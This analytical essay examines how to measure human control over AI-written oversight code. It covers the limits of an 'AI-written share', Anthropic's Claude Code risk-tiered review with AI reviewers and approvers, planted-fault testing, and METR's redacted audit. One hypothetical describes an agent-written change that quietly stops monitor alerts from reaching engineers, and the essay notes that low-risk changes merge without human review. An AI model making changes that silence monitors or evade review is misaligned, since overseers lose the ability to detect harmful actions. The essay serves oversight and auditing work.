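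On the second team, agents write only 10 of the 200 changes, or 5%. One of the 10 tidies the code that sends the monitor's alerts, but it includes a line that stops the alerts from reaching the engineer on duty. The person who merges the change reads only its title, and afterwards the monitor still detects harmful actions but nobody is told about them.

The first team has more control over its AI systems, although its share is 19 times as high. This pair of teams may be unusual, and teams with high shares may review less carefully on average. Testing that would require data on how carefully many teams review their changes, and anyone who had those data could use them to judge control directly, without the share.

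The share doesn't reflect whether people check the code or whether the alerts work. If the first team stopped all its reviews and tests, its share would still be 95%. If Lind were on the second team and had typed the faulty line herself, the team's share would fall to 4.5%, but the alerts would still be silent.

The share does show how much depends on the review of agents' work. If review failed completely, the first team would have 190 unchecked AI-written changes and the second would have 10.

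### When the share is near its ceiling

A share can't exceed 100%, so it has little room to rise at a company where AI already writes most of the code. If the first team's agents took over half of the remaining human work, the team's AI share would go from 95% to 97.5%. An audit like the one at Lind's company, with an interval more than ten points wide, couldn't reliably detect that increase.

The amount of AI-written code can also grow while the share stays the same. Merged pull requests to Claude Code more than doubled from June to September 2026. If Claude wrote 90% of them throughout, it would have written 900 in a month with 1,000 pull requests and 1,800 in a month with 2,000. Reviewers would have had twice as much AI-written work to check in the second month.

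### Some changes matter more than others

A count of changes ignores how much each one matters. Suppose people write 5 changes to blocking rules and agents write 95 changes to tests and dashboards. The AI-written share is 95%, but if each rule change counted 50 times as much as each of the others, the share would be 28%. The weight of 50 is a guess, as any weight a company chose would be.

Reporting separate shares for different types of change avoids the guess, and a company could also separate them by risk. The Claude Code team uses an AI classifier to rate changes as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determines how many people have to approve each change. Such a classifier is oversight code when its ratings determine which of an agent's changes a person must see. If it rated a change to a blocking threshold as low risk, the change might go unreviewed, so the company should check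 some of the low ratings by hand.

### What happens when companies report the share

A company may want its share to look high or low. Companies that sell coding agents can advertise that agents write much of their code, but regulators might worry if agents also write much of the oversight code. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate how much they have automated because they fear government intervention. A company could lower its share without changing how anyone works by counting more of the agent drafts that people edit as human work, or by adding a "mixed" category and leaving it out of the total.

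A target could also change people's work for the worse. If a regulator capped the agents' share at 50%, a team could comply by having people write more of the tests while agents continued to write the blocking rules. Engineers in a hurry might write a monitor by hand when an agent would have done it better. Neither change would give people more control, so regulators should treat the share as background information and set requirements for review and testing instead.

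### Anthropic's case against counting human readers

The Claude Code team questions whether it matters that a person has read the code. Wang and two co-authors call this "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check should catch it. The team tries to minimise the time people spend on each change without increasing incidents or reverts (merged changes that it has to undo).

Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the changes. More agents then search the pull request for bugs, and others vote on each finding. A separate AI review looks for security problems, and open findings from either review block the merge. The classifier then sets the number of human approvals, which @IT lists as follows:

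| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features | None, if the automated reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can still ask for a person's review of a change that wouldn't otherwise need one.

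An agent's approval never counts as a person's under these rules, paddo notes. Claude therefore can't provide either of the two approvals a high-risk change needs. But a low-risk change needs no human approval and can merge based on automated checks alone.

The team is more permissive about the person who requested the change. Its goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one human in the loop, "who can be the author". If Lind asked Claude for a low-risk change and opened the pull request, she could be the only person involved. This goal counts the people involved rather than approvals, so it doesn't mean that Lind could approve her own high-risk change. GitHub's rule for its Copilot agent is stricter and doesn't let whoever requested a pull request approve it.

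The team reports that the share of pull requests it had to revert fell by more than 40% from June to September. If the number of merged pull requests exactly doubled and the reverted share fell by exactly 40%, total reverts would have risen by 20%. The lower share is still a good result per change, but Claude's models also improved over the period, so the new review process may not explain all of the drop.

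The team is right that reading code doesn't guarantee catching its bugs, and automated review doesn't either. Anthropic describes a bug in Claude Code that got past multiple human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and took more than a week to find. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another case, in which one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. @IT reports that about 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so it was finding old problems a few at a time.

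Revert and incident rates are much less informative about oversight code than about an ordinary product. When a product breaks, users complain and the team reverts the change, but when a monitor stops sending alerts, the drop may look like an improvement. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifier was off for eleven months on one system, and a revert rate couldn't have revealed that while nobody knew about it. Revert rates also leave out faults that developers fix with a new change instead of a revert.

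The team also lacks a "circuit breaker" that would automatically require more approvals if reverts or incidents increased. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval. For oversight code, waiting for incidents to increase would be too late, so a failed test of the monitor should also trigger the circuit breaker.

Anthropic now sells a version of this process. In March 2026, it introduced an AI code reviewer. ITPro's *Anthropic says ‘code review has become a bottleneck’* reports that the company insisted approval was "still a human call". In November it launched Claude Ship, which Smith's *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (2026) describes as a set of agents that review pull requests on GitHub. Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* reports that one of these agents can approve changes without a person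 if the customer's policy allows it. Customers also decide whether the developer who created a change counts towards the human approvals it needs.

A company that wants independent review for its monitors has to set up the review rules carefully. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, part of a training course, warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number of approvals, and recommends requiring approval from code owners, the people responsible for particular files.

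### Measures to publish with the share

Five other measures would show more about how much control people keep than the share does. All five apply to oversight code, and most require the company to know which changes AI wrote. The table's figures for the two teams are invented.

| Measure | Team with a 95% share | Team with a 5% share |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written changes merged without independent human review | 0 of 190 | 4 of 10 |
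| AI-written changes reviewed only by the model that wrote them | 0 of 190 | 3 of 10 |
| Serious defects found after merging | 3 | 0 |
| Can agents merge changes to the monitor without a person? | No | Yes |
| Planted faults found | 37 of 40 | Not tested |

**Changes merged without human review** are measured as the share of AI-written changes that no person approved. The company should also report the share that no independent person approved, which adds the changes approved only by the person who commissioned them. Suppose Lind's company estimates that AI wrote 146 changes, of which 30 had no human approval and 50 were approved only by the developer who commissioned them. Then 21% were merged without approval from any person, and 55% (80 of 146) without approval from an independent person.

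The difference could be large in practice. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou's study of 25,264 agent-written pull requests. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's work and made any corrections. Projects merged 81.2% of the pull requests with one reviewer and 80.3% of those with several people involved, so acceptance rates are a poor guide to how many people checked the code. The study covers public projects in mid-2025, and an AI company's rules for its monitors may be stricter.

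**Author and reviewer from the same model.** This is the fraction of AI-written changes whose only AI reviewer was the model that wrote them. The company should publish a second figure counting all of a developer's models as one, because related models may have similar blind spots. In paddo's tests, GPT-6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, both left out the same instruction. The company should report human review separately, because a person could catch what both models miss.

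**Defects by level of review.** Chan and colleagues' Metric 9, "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", uses a random sample of AI-generated work. For each item, the company records what kind of human review it had, how much AI helped with that review, and any defects found. The company then reports how common and severe the defects were and how long they took to find.

Riskier changes usually get more review, so heavily reviewed changes can have more defects even if review doesn't cause them. For example, 15% of twice-reviewed blocking rules might have defects, compared with 2% of unreviewed documentation changes. A company could learn more by randomly choosing some low-risk changes for an extra review and counting the defects found. That count would still leave out defects nobody has noticed, as the second team's zero in the table shows.

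Metric 14 lists what AI systems may do and how much human approval each action needs. For oversight code, the list should cover changing thresholds and prompts, merging and deploying changes, and turning off a monitor. The company should also report how often it made exceptions.

Chan and colleagues caution that practice may differ from the rules and that human approval can be perfunctory. In an Anthropic experiment on permission prompts, covered in Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), 1,053 paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. People may read code changes more carefully, but a list that shows human approval is required still needs some evidence that the approver reads the changes.

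In **planted-fault detection**, staff add known faults to a test copy of the oversight code and measure how many the usual reviewers and tests catch. Lind might include a fault that makes the monitor discard some alerts, to check whether the process would have caught the second team's problem. Nobody should be able to deploy the test copy by accident. In Metric 3, a related test of the finished systems, researchers instruct an AI to subvert work in an isolated environment and measure how often the company's oversight detects it.

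Even if reviewers find all 20 planted faults, the 95% interval for their detection rate runs from 83% to 100%, so they could still be missing one in six. The planted faults also have to resemble real ones. The Claude Code team tests its AI reviewer every day on past changes that caused incidents or needed reverting, which is realistic but leaves out any type of fault the team has never noticed. Adding faults invented by outsiders would help cover those.

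Planted faults are the best of the five measures for checking whether review works, because the company knows in advance which faults reviewers should find. The company should also track how many changes merge without independent review, since reviewers who do well in tests can't catch faults in code they never see.

### Who can check the figures

The company would collect nearly all of these figures itself, and Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations check them. Anthropic recently let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine some comparable data to investigate how quickly Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October.

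thezvi, a newsletter, quotes METR's summary of what it saw. The data included lines of code and pull requests across the company and in some research teams, along with internal surveys and about 15 staff interviews. Anthropic withheld a small number of items that it considered too sensitive. An outside group can therefore get much of the raw material for an AI-written share, although METR's investigation was about the speed of progress, not the authorship or review of oversight code.

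The investigation also shows why outside access is worthwhile. METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". Someone who read only the public report couldn't have learned this.

The public can check little of METR's work. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR was allowed to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR said the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

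Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. That defence is reasonable for information about how Anthropic trains its models, but much weaker for the percentage of monitor changes merged without human review, because that figure wouldn't help a competitor train its models.

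Some details of oversight need to stay private. A list of the planted faults that reviewers missed could show an attacker where a monitor is weak. Chan and colleagues consider overall detection rates less sensitive than breakdowns that reveal specific weaknesses, so a company could publish the overall rates and give the breakdowns only to the evaluator. Before the work begins, the company and the evaluator should agree on a short list of results that the company can't redact, including unfavourable ones.

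The evaluator also needs to choose what to check. Anthropic's staff collected data for METR and helped with the analysis, which was probably necessary because the subject was so complicated. For oversight code, an evaluator could draw a random sample of changes directly from the repository and the configuration service, then ask for the session log and approval record for each one. Any change with missing records would count as unknown, so the company couldn't improve its figures by leaving gaps.
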